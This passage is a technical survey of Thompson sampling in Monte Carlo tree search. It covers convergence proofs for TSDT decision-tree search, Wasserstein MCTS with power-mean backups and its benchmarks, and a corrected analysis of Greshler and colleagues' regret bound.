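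The proof first shows that the search visits every node infinitely often. Suppose the search stopped choosing some child after a certain pass. That child's posterior would stay fixed, with a standard deviation above zero. The means and standard deviations of its siblings are bounded, so on every later visit to the parent, the child would have a probability of at least c of producing the highest draw, for some fixed c > 0. The probability that the search passes over the child on k visits in a row is at most (1 − c)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The search therefore returns to every child of the root infinitely often, and by the same argument to every node below.

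This step does not assume that any value has converged, so it avoids the circularity in the argument for DNG-MCTS.

In a finished tree, with enough examples, each leaf's most common observed class becomes the truly most likely class and stays so. From then on, the program's predictions at that leaf are correct with a fixed probability, so by the law of large numbers the fraction that are correct converges to the leaf's true accuracy. The finitely many earlier predictions have less and less weight in this fraction. Each leaf's variance is at most about 1 divided by its number of examples, so the variance tends to zero as that number grows.

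The proof then works up the tree. If the values of all a node's children converge, their maximum also converges, and the node's variance tends to zero under either backup. The posterior of the best action eventually overlaps very little with those of the other actions, so Thompson sampling chooses the best action with probability tending to 1.

The value of an unfinished tree still changes during the search. As in Bayes-UCT, however, the backup recalculates it from the current posteriors of the tree's children, so old, low values are not kept in an average. The accuracy of a finished tree stays constant because new examples come from the same distribution regardless of what the search has chosen.

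Thompson sampling plays a small part in this proof, because any selection rule that visits every node infinitely often would make the values converge. In the doctoral thesis *Optimal Decision Trees via Search*, Chaouki (2024) proved the same kind of convergence for a version with UCB selection and for one that chooses random actions with slowly decreasing probability. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DNG-MCTS converges, although Chaouki believes that it does.

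### What the proof assumes

The attributes must be categorical, with finitely many values, and a path through the decision tree can use each attribute only once. The number of decision trees is therefore finite and every sequence of splits ends, so the induction can start from the lowest level. A continuous attribute such as age would allow infinitely many split points. Adding a split leads to a single known tree, so the planner has no transition probabilities to learn.

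The examples must be independent draws from a distribution that does not change, and the stream must never end. If the relation between attributes and classes changed over time, old examples would distort TSDT's estimates, just as old returns distort those of DNG-MCTS.

The proof also assumes that each node has a single best action, an assumption that often fails in this problem. In the example with two equal attributes, splitting on either one first leads to an equally good tree, and the planner can then split the two leaves in either order. The values still converge despite such ties, but the tied actions share the probability of 1 that a single best action would have received.

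### No rate of convergence

The theorem gives no regret rate. It does not bound the number of passes TSDT needs to find a good decision tree, or the loss after a given number of passes.

Although the proof guarantees infinite visits, the wait for the next one could be very long. Suppose a useful split has a posterior of 0.45 ± 0.049 after its first batch of examples, while a sibling's value has settled at 0.75. The useful split produces the higher draw about once in two billion visits. With the variance raised to the power 0.75, this rises to about once in 500 visits. The theorem applies in both cases because the modified variance still tends to zero, but only the second search would be practical.

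A second theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on visits to a child node, which grows with the logarithm of visits to its parent. The bound applies only where all of the parent's children are finished trees, and it is very weak. For a child with two leaves, one sibling and batches of 100 examples, it guarantees only one visit to the child after 10,000 visits to the parent, with probability 99.3%. The proof also uses a lower bound on the variance that the preceding lemma establishes only for smaller numbers of examples, so even the logarithmic rate is uncertain for long searches.

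Chaouki and colleagues left finite-time guarantees to future work. A finite-time bound for another Thompson sampling tree search appeared the same year. For decision trees, Chaouki obtained a finite-time guarantee only by replacing MCTS with branch and bound, which discards parts of the search that cannot contain the best tree. The resulting algorithm, Online-Branches, is described in Chaouki's thesis and keeps a window of n recent examples. The probability that it returns the best tree approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

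### Tests against greedy methods

Chaouki and colleagues first used the problem in which the class depends on whether two attributes are equal, with 5 to 100 attributes and 20 runs for each size. The greedy online algorithms VFDT and EFDT rarely found the optimal tree, especially with many attributes. TSDT and Fast-TSDT always found it with 400 passes and 40,000 examples. Even with 100 attributes, the search only has to pick one of the two useful attributes by chance. Once it expands a tree that splits on that attribute, the data collected there show that splitting on the other gives a perfect leaf.

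Chaouki later ran a version with the faster backup on more data streams, with limits of 200,000 examples and five minutes. In the XOR streams, the class depends on whether the first two attributes differ. The random-tree streams take their classes from randomly generated decision trees. Each entry gives the accuracy of the final tree and its number of splits, from a single random seed:

| Stream | VFDT | TSDT | UCB version | Online-Branches |
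|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, 50 attributes | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 |
| XOR, 100 attributes | 45%, 67 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 |
| XOR, 200 attributes | 50%, 61 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 |
| XOR, 500 attributes | 54%, 31 | 44%, 3 | 100%, 3 | 100%, 3 |
| Random tree 1 | 100%, 35 | 96%, 23 | 87%, 13 | 100%, 21 |
| Random tree 2 | 89%, 75 | 85%, 12 | 85%, 5 | 89%, 70 |
| Random tree 3 | 84%, 115 | 74%, 4 | 76%, 4 | 88%, 50 |

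TSDT clearly outperformed VFDT on XOR problems with 100 or 200 attributes, but did no better than guessing with 500. On the first random tree, VFDT did better even on the objective that TSDT optimizes. With λ = 0.001, VFDT's tree scored 1 − 0.035 = 0.965 and TSDT's scored 0.960 − 0.023 = 0.937.

### Tests against optimal-tree methods

Chaouki and colleagues also compared TSDT with DL8.5 and OSDT, which search for optimal decision trees on a fixed dataset. They used five-fold cross-validation and limited each run to ten minutes. TSDT received the datasets as streams, with up to 10,000 passes of 100 examples each. A million examples is far more than these datasets contain, so TSDT must have processed the same rows many times. In that setting, the theorem concerns the best tree for the training data, which may not be the best for new data.

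The strongest results came from MONK1, an artificial benchmark. DL8.5 and OSDT accept only yes-or-no attributes, so the user has to convert each multi-valued attribute into several binary ones. One conversion of MONK1 allows a perfect tree with eight leaves, which Fast-TSDT found in much less time than OSDT. Another conversion makes the problem much harder, and only Fast-TSDT reached 100% test accuracy on it, with a tree of 19 leaves. On the original attributes, Fast-TSDT found the smallest perfect tree, with 27 leaves, and TSDT found one with 28.

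Fast-TSDT also had the best trade-off between accuracy and size on MONK2 and MONK3. On the other four datasets (tic-tac-toe positions, car evaluations, criminal reoffending and credit risk), OSDT did slightly better. DL8.5 was the fastest algorithm but had the worst trade-off and tended to overfit. OSDT and the original TSDT often reached the ten-minute limit, while Fast-TSDT was usually quicker.

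The thesis recommends the UCB or random-exploration version over TSDT, which Chaouki found slower because it must sample from the posteriors at every step and keep updating its class predictions. Online-Branches finished within the five-minute limit on every stream. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) states that the fastest current methods for finding optimal trees on fixed datasets also use branch and bound.

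## Wasserstein MCTS and its convergence rate, 2023 to 2025

TSDT's convergence theorem gives no rate and applies only to decision trees. *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* gives a convergence rate for Thompson sampling in general planning problems. Dam, Stenger and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2023 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

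Wasserstein MCTS keeps a Gaussian distribution for the value of every state and every action in the tree. It computes a state's distribution as a generalized average of its actions' distributions, called a Wasserstein barycentre, whereas Bayes-UCT used the distribution of the maximum of the actions' values. A parameter p moves the average towards the maximum.

### Averaging distributions

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions μ and ν is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving probability:

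W_q(μ, ν) = (min E[d(X, Y)^q])^(1/q)

Here d(X, Y) is the distance between values X and Y, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws from μ with draws from ν. When d is ordinary distance on a line, pairing equal percentiles achieves the minimum, so the median is paired with the median and the 90th percentile with the 90th.

The barycentre of several distributions νᵢ, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, is the distribution ν that minimizes

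Σ wᵢ W_q(ν, νᵢ)^q

With squared distance, the barycentre of several Gaussians is another Gaussian, whose mean and standard deviation are the weighted averages of theirs. For 0 ± 1 and 100 ± 1 with equal weights, this gives 50 ± 1, whereas a mixture of the two would have a standard deviation of about 50. *Propagating Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters* (Metelli, Likmeta and Restelli, 2019) had already used barycentres to pass on uncertainty about values in reinforcement learning without a search tree.

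### From the barycentre to the power mean

An average of the actions' values underestimates a state, because it includes the bad actions, while the maximum of noisy estimates overestimates it. As a compromise, Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had proposed the power mean:

m = (Σ wᵢ mᵢ^p)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average, and as p grows, it approaches the largest mᵢ. Their algorithm, Power-UCT, combined this backup with UCB selection.

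Dam, Stenger and colleagues derived the same formula by changing the cost in the Wasserstein distance. They used the α-divergence, which for positive numbers x and y is

D(x‖y) = y · f(x/y), with f(u) = [u^α − 1 − α(u − 1)] / [α(α − 1)]

For α = −1 this simplifies to (x − y)²/(2x). If x is the parent's value and y a child's, dividing by x penalizes high parent values relatively less than squared distance does, so the best parent value lies above the children's average.

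To find it for any α, minimize Σ wᵢ D(m‖mᵢ) over m. The derivative of each term is [(m/mᵢ)^(α−1) − 1]/(α − 1). Setting the weighted sum of these derivatives to zero gives

m^(1−α) = Σ wᵢ mᵢ^(1−α)

which is the power mean with p = 1 − α. The same calculation for the standard deviations gives a power mean of the σᵢ.

This derivation has a gap for Gaussians because the proof in the preprint minimizes lower bounds on the Wasserstein distance, and the minimizer of a lower bound need not minimize the distance itself. The α-divergence is also undefined for negative numbers, which every Gaussian can produce. The Gaussian formulas are therefore best understood as a practical approximation when p is greater than 1. The derivation works better for a second version of the model, which represents each value by a fixed number of sample points. If all the points are positive, each of the parent's points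 is exactly the power mean of the corresponding points of its children.

### The example with p = 1 and p = 100

In the search, each action's weight is its share of the visits to the state. If n(s, a) of the N(s) visits took action a, the backup is

V_mean(s) = (Σ [n(s, a)/N(s)] · Q_mean(s, a)^p)^(1/p)

V_std(s) = (Σ [n(s, a)/N(s)] · Q_std(s, a)^p)^(1/p)

Suppose a state has the two actions from the earlier example, A at 15 ± 10 and B at 20 ± 2, with equal numbers of visits:

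| p | Mean of the state | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 17.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 9.9 |

As p grows, the state's mean approaches that of B, the better action, but its standard deviation approaches that of A, the worse one. Both are close to these limits at p = 100. The exact maximum of the two values has a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The power mean therefore never includes the value of being able to find out which action is better, and with large p its standard deviation is more than twice that of the exact maximum.

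Even if A received only 1% of the visits, the parent's standard deviation would still be 9.5 at p = 100, compared with 2.1 at p = 1. This uncertainty affects Thompson sampling one level higher. If the parent in the table had a sibling at 25 ± 2, and we ignore rewards and discounting between the levels, the search would choose the parent 12% of the time with p = 1 and 31% with p = 100.

The power mean depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 100 to both actions' means would change the result for p = 10 from 18.8 to 117.7, not 118.8. Dam, Stenger and colleagues scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 in all but one of their test problems.

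### Random transitions and shrinking uncertainty

An action's mean is its average immediate reward plus the discounted average of the means of the states it has led to, weighted by visits. Its standard deviation is the discounted average of those states' standard deviations:

Q_std(s, a) = γ · Σ N(s′) V_std(s′) / n(s, a)

This formula leaves out uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Suppose an action has led twice to a state worth 0 ± 1 and twice to a state worth 100 ± 1. With γ = 0.95, the formula gives the action a value of 47.5 ± 0.95, although the standard error of an estimate from four random transitions is about 24. DNG-MCTS represents this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution over the transition probabilities.

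A power mean lies between its smallest and largest inputs, so the backup cannot make a state more certain than its most certain action. Uncertainty therefore has to shrink from the bottom of the tree upwards. Dam, Stenger and colleagues cite the central limit theorem and assume that the variance of an action's value falls in inverse proportion to its number of visits.

### Optimistic selection and Thompson sampling

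The optimistic version of the algorithm follows the action with the highest

Q_mean(s, a) + C · Q_std(s, a) · √(ln N(s))

With C = √2, this is the Bayes-UCT2 rule of Tesauro and colleagues, so the two algorithms differ only in their backup. The Thompson sampling version draws each action's value from a Gaussian with mean Q_mean and standard deviation Q_std.

### The rate of n^(−1/2)

The 2025 conference version gives a convergence rate of O(n^(−1/2)) for the error of the estimated value at the root under Thompson sampling, where n is the number of simulated trajectories, although its abstract describes this as convergence "to the optimal policy". The rate has no term for tree depth, so any effect of depth is in the hidden constant.

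The preprint had a faster rate for a weaker quantity. For K actions with values between 0 and 1, it bounds the bias, which is the difference between the expected estimate at the root and the true value, by a constant times

(K − 1) · (1 + V ln(nΔ²/V)/Δ²) / n

where V is the largest variance of a single result and Δ is a gap between actions. An estimate that is 0.3 too high in half of all searches and 0.3 too low in the other half has no bias at all. The typical size of the error cannot generally fall faster than n^(−1/2) when rewards are random, because even an average of n independent results has a random error of that order.

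The proof in the preprint first bounds how often Thompson sampling chooses an action with gap Δₖ. The expected number of choices is at most a constant times (1 + V ln(nΔₖ²/V)/Δₖ²). For V = 0.25, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 passes, the expression in parentheses is about 151, or 1.5% of the passes. The few bad choices lower the node's average only slightly. The proof then shows that the node's value concentrates polynomially, meaning the probability of an error above ε is at most C n^(−α) ε^(−β) for some positive constants C, α and β. Induction extends these results from the lowest level to the root. A further theorem shows that the probability of recommending a wrong action at the root falls as an unspecified negative power of n.

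### The assumption about drift

The whole argument depends on the assumption that, in the bandit at each node, after T plays of action k, the average result is Gaussian with mean μₖ and variance Vₖ/T, and the expected average converges to μₖ.

Dam, Stenger and colleagues call this a non-stationary bandit, but the first half of the assumption removes most of the difficulty by centring the average on its final value μₖ from the first play onwards. In a real search tree, early averages are usually too low, as on the left branch of the two-move task. Because the assumption rules out this drift, they can take their main lemmas from Jin and colleagues' 2022 analysis of Thompson sampling in ordinary bandits.

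The induction proves only polynomial concentration at each node, but the node above needs Gaussian averages, which is a much stronger property. The preprint assumes this property again instead of deriving it. Shah and colleagues had enlarged the exploration bonus because the results from a lower bandit do not generally concentrate that well.

The preprint also has two smaller problems. It defines Δ in its bound as the largest gap, although among suboptimal actions, the one with the smallest gap is usually visited most. Its induction assumes that each action leads to a single next state, but the algorithm is meant for random transitions.

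Dam, Stenger and colleagues believed theirs was the first convergence rate for tree search with Thompson sampling. The proof in the preprint supports this rate only on the assumption that the values at every node already behave like results from an ordinary Gaussian bandit.

### Why large p is harder

The preprint's bound of order ln n / n also applies only to p = 1, because its proof replaces the power mean at the root with an ordinary average. For general p, an earlier theorem in the preprint raises the corresponding term to the power 1/p. With p = 100, n = 10,000 passes and constants omitted, (ln n / n)^(1/100) is about 0.93, so the bound is practically useless for values between 0 and 1.

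With a large p, one lucky visit can inflate a state's estimated value. Suppose 99 of a state's 100 visits went to a good action with a value of 0.6, and the other went to a different action and happened to return 1. The ordinary average is 0.604, but the power mean with p = 100 is 0.955. Even if the lucky action still had only one visit after 10,000 visits to the state, the power mean would be 0.91. A search with a large p therefore relies on the selection rule to revisit promising actions until such errors disappear. When the estimates for all actions are accurate, a large p helps, because bad actions lower the power mean less than they lower an ordinary average.

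Later work on power-mean search with UCB selection treats this more carefully. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) restates the central theorem of *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The theorem covers p up to 2 if α ≤ β/2, but requires 0 < α − β/p < 1 for larger p. If α = β/2 and β ≥ 8, this condition rules out any p ≥ 8/3.

In *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026) proved a convergence rate of n^(−1/2) for every fixed finite p. Their bound covers the expected size of the error at the root, not just its bias, and allows an action to lead randomly to one of several next states. They used the polynomial bonus C · N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), where C is any positive constant, N is the number of visits to the state and n is the number of visits to the action.

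When different routes reach the same state at the same depth, such as "left then up" and "up then left" on a grid, the search merges them. It keeps separate values for the same state at different depths, because the number of remaining steps affects what the state is worth. The convergence rate applies to a fixed planning horizon, beyond which the search relies on rollouts.

This proof still needs a stricter condition for deeper trees. Tran and colleagues require the exponent β to exceed 8 at the root and to more than quadruple with each level down, much as in the proof by Shah and colleagues. Results from a fixed rollout policy can meet this condition however large β must be, but only with larger constants, which the O(n^(−1/2)) bound omits.

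### Thompson sampling with a bonus

These results do not cover Thompson sampling. *Beyond Expected Values*, from Dam's group, returns to it with two algorithms for planning that aims to avoid very bad outcomes. Each algorithm keeps a set of possible values for every action and draws random probabilities for them from a Dirichlet distribution. It scores the action by the average of the worst outcomes under those probabilities. If the fraction of outcomes counted as "worst" is set to 100%, the score is the ordinary mean.

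Both algorithms add a polynomial bonus to the sampled score. This keeps the search from neglecting actions while the values below them are still changing. The proof of the n^(−1/2) rate uses this bonus.

The bonus is large compared with the spread of the random draws. At a state with 10,000 visits, an action with 100 visits gets a bonus of C. If results lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the sampled mean after 100 visits is at most about 0.05. Unless C is very small, the bonus therefore causes most of the exploration, and the theorem gives little information about how Thompson sampling would perform alone.

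### A rate is not a regret bound

A finite-time regret bound limits the search's total loss after any given number of passes. The n^(−1/2) rate instead describes the accuracy of one estimated value, and it does not specify the constant. After 10,000 passes, the error bound would be 0.01 with a constant of 1, but 10 with a constant of 1,000, which is too large to be informative if values lie between 0 and 1.

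An accurate root value does not guarantee a good recommendation either. If the two best actions are worth 0.60 and 0.59, a search can estimate the root's value to within 0.01 and still recommend the wrong one. The preprint has a separate theorem on wrong recommendations, but it gives no explicit exponent or constant.

The bound on bad choices is closer to a regret bound. Multiplying the expected number of times each action is chosen by its gap, then summing over actions, gives a cumulative regret at a single node that grows with the logarithm of n. This again requires the assumption that removes the drift. In 2024, Greshler and colleagues instead bounded the Bayesian regret of a whole tree search.

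### Five problems with random transitions

Dam, Stenger and colleagues compared both versions of Wasserstein MCTS with UCT, Power-UCT and DNG-MCTS on five small problems. They averaged the discounted rewards over 50 runs.

In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice but moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Thompson sampling did better there than the optimistic rule and all the baselines. It also did clearly better in Taxi, where the agent must collect three passengers on a 7 × 6 grid and slips 10% of the time. Only the Thompson sampling version picked up all three.

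The optimistic rule learned fastest and reached the best results in RiverSwim, a chain of five states where moving towards the large reward often fails. In NChain, a similar task in which 20% of moves go the wrong way, Thompson sampling improved faster but the optimistic rule reached a higher peak. In SixArms, where the actions least likely to succeed lead to the largest rewards, only Wasserstein MCTS got good results.

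The comparison with DNG-MCTS may be unfair. The preprint used the settings that Bai and colleagues recommended, which suit costs in the tens or hundreds, but scaled the rewards in these five problems to between 0 and 1, so DNG-MCTS would explore for much longer than it needs to. The baselines also did not include Bayes-UCT or any other search that backs up the maximum of Gaussians, so the tests do not show whether the barycentre is the better backup.

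### RockSample and PocMan

For partially observable problems, the main competing method was D2NG-POMCP, the version of DNG-MCTS for hidden states. In RockSample, Thompson sampling with the barycentre backup beat both UCT and D2NG-POMCP on all three maps, the largest of which had 35 rocks and 40 actions.

The PocMan results give average discounted rewards, with standard errors, for different numbers of simulations:

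| Algorithm | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein MCTS, Thompson sampling | 67.4 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.8 | 77.7 ± 1.2 |
| Wasserstein MCTS, optimistic | 50.9 ± 0.6 | 51.0 ± 0.6 | 52.2 ± 0.8 | 54.6 ± 1.1 |
| D2NG-POMCP | 71.6 ± 0.6 | 75.4 ± 1.5 | 76.9 ± 6.4 | 72.2 ± 0.0 |
| UCT | 23.4 ± 1.0 | 23.6 ± 1.1 | 24.9 ± 3.4 | 28.5 ± 3.8 |

Thompson sampling scored higher with 1,024 simulations than the optimistic rule did with 65,536. However, the two versions used different backups, because Dam, Stenger and colleagues tried several values of p for each and kept the best, which was p = 100 for Thompson sampling and p = 1 for the optimistic rule. The table therefore compares two tuned combinations of selection rule and backup, not just two selection rules.

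Wasserstein MCTS's advantage over D2NG-POMCP is doubtful. D2NG-POMCP was better with 1,024 simulations, and the differences at 4,096 and 32,768 are well within the margins of error. Wasserstein MCTS is far ahead only in the last column, where the standard error of 0.0 for D2NG-POMCP is implausible for a random game.

UCT's very low scores may come from its settings. PocMan was the only problem with unscaled rewards. Eating a food pellet adds 10 and dying subtracts 100, but the preprint gives UCT's exploration constant as √2 throughout. An action with 256 of 1,024 visits would get an exploration bonus of only 0.23, so UCT would hardly explore. Wasserstein MCTS started with a standard deviation of 30, which suits these rewards much better.

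A plain-language summary of the 2025 paper reports improvements of 20–80% over existing methods in many cases. The best p for Thompson sampling was at least 10 on all nine test problems and 100 on six of them. The algorithm thus worked best with a backup close to the maximum, where the preprint's guarantee is weakest.

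## The finite-time regret bound for Thompson sampling tree search, 2024

Wasserstein MCTS has a convergence rate but no regret bound for the whole search. In *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning*, Greshler and colleagues proved a finite-time bound on the Bayesian regret of a Thompson sampling tree search, to their knowledge the first. The rate in their theorem is correct, but the printed constant is too small and one step of the proof fails. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound whenever the search is too short to cover the whole tree.

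### Search as the discovery of rewards

The planner searches a tree of depth H in which every action leads to one known next state. Each state-action pair has a fixed reward between −R_max and R_max, which is unknown at the start. On each step, the search picks one pair at the edge of the explored tree and reveals its reward.

Greshler and colleagues treat the rewards that a planner has not yet computed as random quantities, even though a planner with a perfect simulator could compute any of them. They took this idea from research on meta-reasoning, which studies how a program should divide its computing time. The prior over rewards can come from a neural network, and it determines how likely each path through the tree is to be the best one.

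Regret depends only on the first action of each explored path. If z_t is the pair explored at step t, A_root(z_t) the root action above it, and A* the best root action, then

Regret(T) = Σ [Q(A*) − Q(A_root(z_t))]

where the sum runs over the T steps and Q(a) is the Q value of root action a. In the earlier two-move task, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.6. Every step spent below right therefore costs 0.4, and every step below left costs nothing, even one that explores the worthless sequence left-left.

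The search chooses each pair at the edge of the tree with the probability that it lies on the optimal path, given the rewards revealed so far. This is Thompson sampling with paths as the arms. Greshler and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that under this rule

E[Regret(T)] ≤ H · R_max · √(½ · |Z| · h(z*) · T)

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the depth of the tree and R_max the largest absolute reward, so H · R_max is the largest absolute return.
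- |Z| is the number of state-action pairs in the whole tree.
- z* is the last pair on the optimal path, which identifies the whole path.
- h(z*) is the entropy of z* under the prior.
- T is the number of search steps.

Entropy measures the planner's uncertainty about which path is best. It equals −Σ p ln p, in nats, where the sum runs over the possible values of z* and p is the probability of each. It is 0 if one path has probability 1, and ln n if n paths are equally likely. A network that makes confident and correct predictions gives a low entropy and therefore a low bound.

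### The information ratio

The proof adapts an argument that Russo and Van Roy developed for ordinary bandits in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. Their central quantity is the information ratio:

Γ_t = (expected regret at step t)² / I_t

Here I_t is the information that step t is expected to provide about which arm is best, measured as the expected reduction in entropy. If the ratio is small, a step can have high regret only if it also provides a lot of information about the best arm.

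For example, suppose one of two arms always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and a fair coin decides which is which. Thompson sampling picks the wrong arm half the time, so its expected regret on the first step is 0.5. Either result reveals the better arm, so the information gained is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The ratio of squared expected regret to information gained is 0.5²/0.69 ≈ 0.36.

To get from the ratio to a regret bound, suppose Γ_t never exceeds some number G. The expected regret at step t is √(Γ_t · I_t), which is at most √(G · I_t). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a sum of T square roots is at most √T times the square root of the sum of the quantities inside them. Total expected regret is therefore at most

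√(G · T · ΣI_t)

By the chain rule for information, the expected gains from successive steps add up to the information from all the steps together. The planner cannot learn more about the best arm than it was missing at the start, so the sum is at most the initial entropy h(A*). This gives

E[Regret(T)] ≤ √(G · h(A*) · T)

It remains to find G. Let p_a be the current probability that arm a is best, and let d_ab be the change in arm a's expected reward if the planner learned that arm b is best. Thompson sampling plays arm a with probability p_a, so its expected regret on the next step is Σ p_a d_aa. With K arms, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

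(Σ_a p_a d_aa)² ≤ K Σ_a p_a² d_aa² ≤ K Σ_a Σ_b p_a p_b d_ab²

The last step only adds terms that are zero or positive.

Pinsker's inequality then connects these changes in the mean to information. For rewards with a range of at most 1, it implies d_ab² ≤ ½D_ab. Here D_ab is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of arm a's reward would change if the planner learned that b is best. The expected information gain is exactly Σ_a Σ_b p_a p_b D_ab, so the ratio is at most K/2 and

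E[Regret(T)] ≤ √(½ · K · h(A*) · T)

This is lower than the 14√(KT) of Bubeck and Liu whenever the entropy is below 392 nats, which covers any realistic number of arms.

The factor K appears because, in the worst case, a result from one arm gives no information about the others. Russo and Van Roy showed that the ratio is at most ½ if each step reveals the reward every arm would have given, and at most d/2 if the mean rewards are a linear function of d unknown numbers.

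### What had to change for trees

The set of arms changes during tree search because revealing a pair replaces it with the pairs below it. The best available arm changes too. For example, if the best plan is left then right, the search should first explore left and then left-right. Greshler and colleagues handled this by measuring information about z*, the end of the optimal path in the complete tree. Together with the history, z* determines which available pair is best at any step, so information about that pair cannot exceed information about z*. They also replaced the number of arms K with |Z|, which is at least as large as the number of pairs available at any time.

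The rewards cause more difficulty. In a bandit, the planner's regret depends directly on the rewards it sees, but a step in a tree reveals only the reward of a single move. Regret there depends on the value of a root action, which may combine many moves that the search has not explored.

Greshler and colleagues therefore defined a substitute reward Y_t(z) for each available pair z. It is a value for the root action above z, drawn from the posterior after updating it as if the reward of z had been revealed. They stated that the expected regret equals the expected sum of Y_t(z_t*) − Y_t(z_t), where z_t* is the available pair on the optimal path. The substitute rewards are not independent across steps. Russo and Van Roy had assumed independent outcomes but did not use that assumption in their argument.

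Once the substitutes replace the bandit rewards, the rest of the proof follows the bandit proof. The values of root actions lie between −H·R_max and H·R_max, so the bound from Pinsker's inequality must include a factor for their range.

### The constant

Lemma 1 in the printed proof has the wrong factor. It states that if a quantity lies between −B and B, its means under two distributions differ by at most B√(D/2), where D is the divergence between them. A coin toss that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so that B = 1, gives a counterexample. A fair coin has mean 0, and a coin with a 60% chance of heads has mean 0.2. The divergence of the biased coin from the fair one is about 0.0201, so the lemma would limit the difference in means to 0.100, but the actual difference is 0.2.

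The proof of the lemma uses only the largest difference in probability for any single outcome. It should sum the differences over all outcomes, which gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 here. The standard form of Pinsker's inequality uses the full range 2B instead of B and bounds the difference by 0.201.

The theorem also fails with the printed constant. A tree with a single move and two actions is a counterexample, where one action is worth +1, the other is worth −1, and a fair coin decides which. Thompson sampling picks the wrong action half the time and then loses 2, so its expected regret after one step is 1. With H = 1, R_max = 1, |Z| = 2 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, the theorem's bound is only 0.83.

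Using the full range doubles the bound to

E[Regret(T)] ≤ 2 · H · R_max · √(½ · |Z| · h(z*) · T)

and leaves its dependence on |Z|, entropy and T unchanged. The same adjustment appears in work on ordinary bandits by Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*. For linear bandits with rewards between −1 and 1, they use a limit of 2d on the information ratio, four times the d/2 that holds for a range of 1. Since regret depends on the square root of the ratio, the regret bound doubles.

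If returns lie between 0 and 1, the range is 1 and the bound is simply √(½ · |Z| · h(z*) · T).

### A step that reveals nothing

The substitute rewards have a more serious problem than the constant. For example, a tree might have two moves and four endings, one with reward 1 and the others with reward 0. Each ending is equally likely to be the one with reward 1, and the first move never gives any reward. On the first step, Thompson sampling picks the wrong side half the time, so its expected regret is 0.5.

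The step always reveals a reward of 0, which gives no information about where the winning ending is, so the planner's expected value for either root action remains 0.5. The substitutes for both actions therefore have a mean of 0.5, and the substitute regret is 0 rather than 0.5. Because the step provides no information, the information ratio for the true regret is infinite.

True and substitute regret are not equal whenever the planner sees a reward but is still uncertain about the value of the root action above it. This is common in planning because many tasks give a reward only at the end.

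A different argument still proves the rate. For each available pair z, let p_z be the current probability that z lies on the optimal path. The expected regret of the next step is Σ p_z g_z, where g_z is how much the expected value of the root action above z would rise if the planner learned that z is on the optimal path.

Some of the available pairs may end paths that the search has already fully revealed. Suppose such a path has return v. If the path is known to be optimal, the root action that begins it is worth exactly v. Without that knowledge, the root action is worth at least v, because the planner can always take this path. So g_z is zero or negative, and these pairs add nothing to the bound.

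For any other pair, Pinsker's inequality gives

g_z ≤ W · √(½ · ln(1/p_z))

where W is the range of possible returns. This holds because learning that an event of probability p has happened can change a distribution by a divergence of at most ln(1/p). Let q_t be the probability that step t reveals a new reward, and h_t the entropy of z* at that time. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the expected regret of the step is at most W√(½ · q_t · h_t).

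The sum of the q_t is, on average, the expected number of rewards revealed, which cannot exceed |Z|. The entropy h_t is on average no greater than h(z*), because observations reduce uncertainty on average. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again, this time over the steps, gives

E[Regret(T)] ≤ W · √(½ · |Z| · h(z*) · T)

For W = 2 · H · R_max this is the corrected theorem, and for returns between 0 and 1 it has the original factor of ½. The argument assumes that one visit to a pair reveals its reward completely, so it does not support Greshler and colleagues' remark that their derivation extends to noisy rewards, where the search may need many visits to the same pair.

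### Two simpler bounds

The same reasoning gives two other limits on regret with less work. Since q_t is at most 1, the expected regret is at most

W · T · √(½ · h(z*))

The expected regret at each step is at most W · q_t, so the total expected regret is also at most W · |Z|, however long the search runs.

A planner that ignored every result and drew its root action from the prior on each step would still have regret of at most W · T · √(½ · h(z*)). This limit is lower than the bound in Theorem 1 whenever T is smaller than |Z|, meaning the budget is too small to reveal the whole tree. Tree search is usually used for this reason, but in that case the theorem does not show that the search learns anything, because its bound is low only when the prior was already good.

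With more than |Z| steps, the theorem can improve on both simpler limits, but only until T reaches 2|Z|/h(z*). After that, W · |Z| is lower. If the entropy is above 2 nats, the theorem never gives the lowest of the three limits. After |Z| steps, an exhaustive search would already have found every reward and the best action.

### A tree with 1,024 endings

A binary tree of depth 10 has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 state-action pairs and 1,024 leaves. If returns lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so a bound is informative only if it is below T.

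If all endings are equally likely to be the best, the entropy is ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 nats and the theorem's bound is √(7,091 · T). This is below T only after about 7,090 steps, more than three times the number needed to reveal the whole tree. With an entropy of 0.1 nats, the bound is √(102.3 · T), which is below T after about 102 steps.

The last column of the table gives the lower of the two simpler limits:

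| Steps T | Theorem, equally likely endings | Theorem, 0.1 nats | Simpler limits, 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 842 | 101 | 22 |
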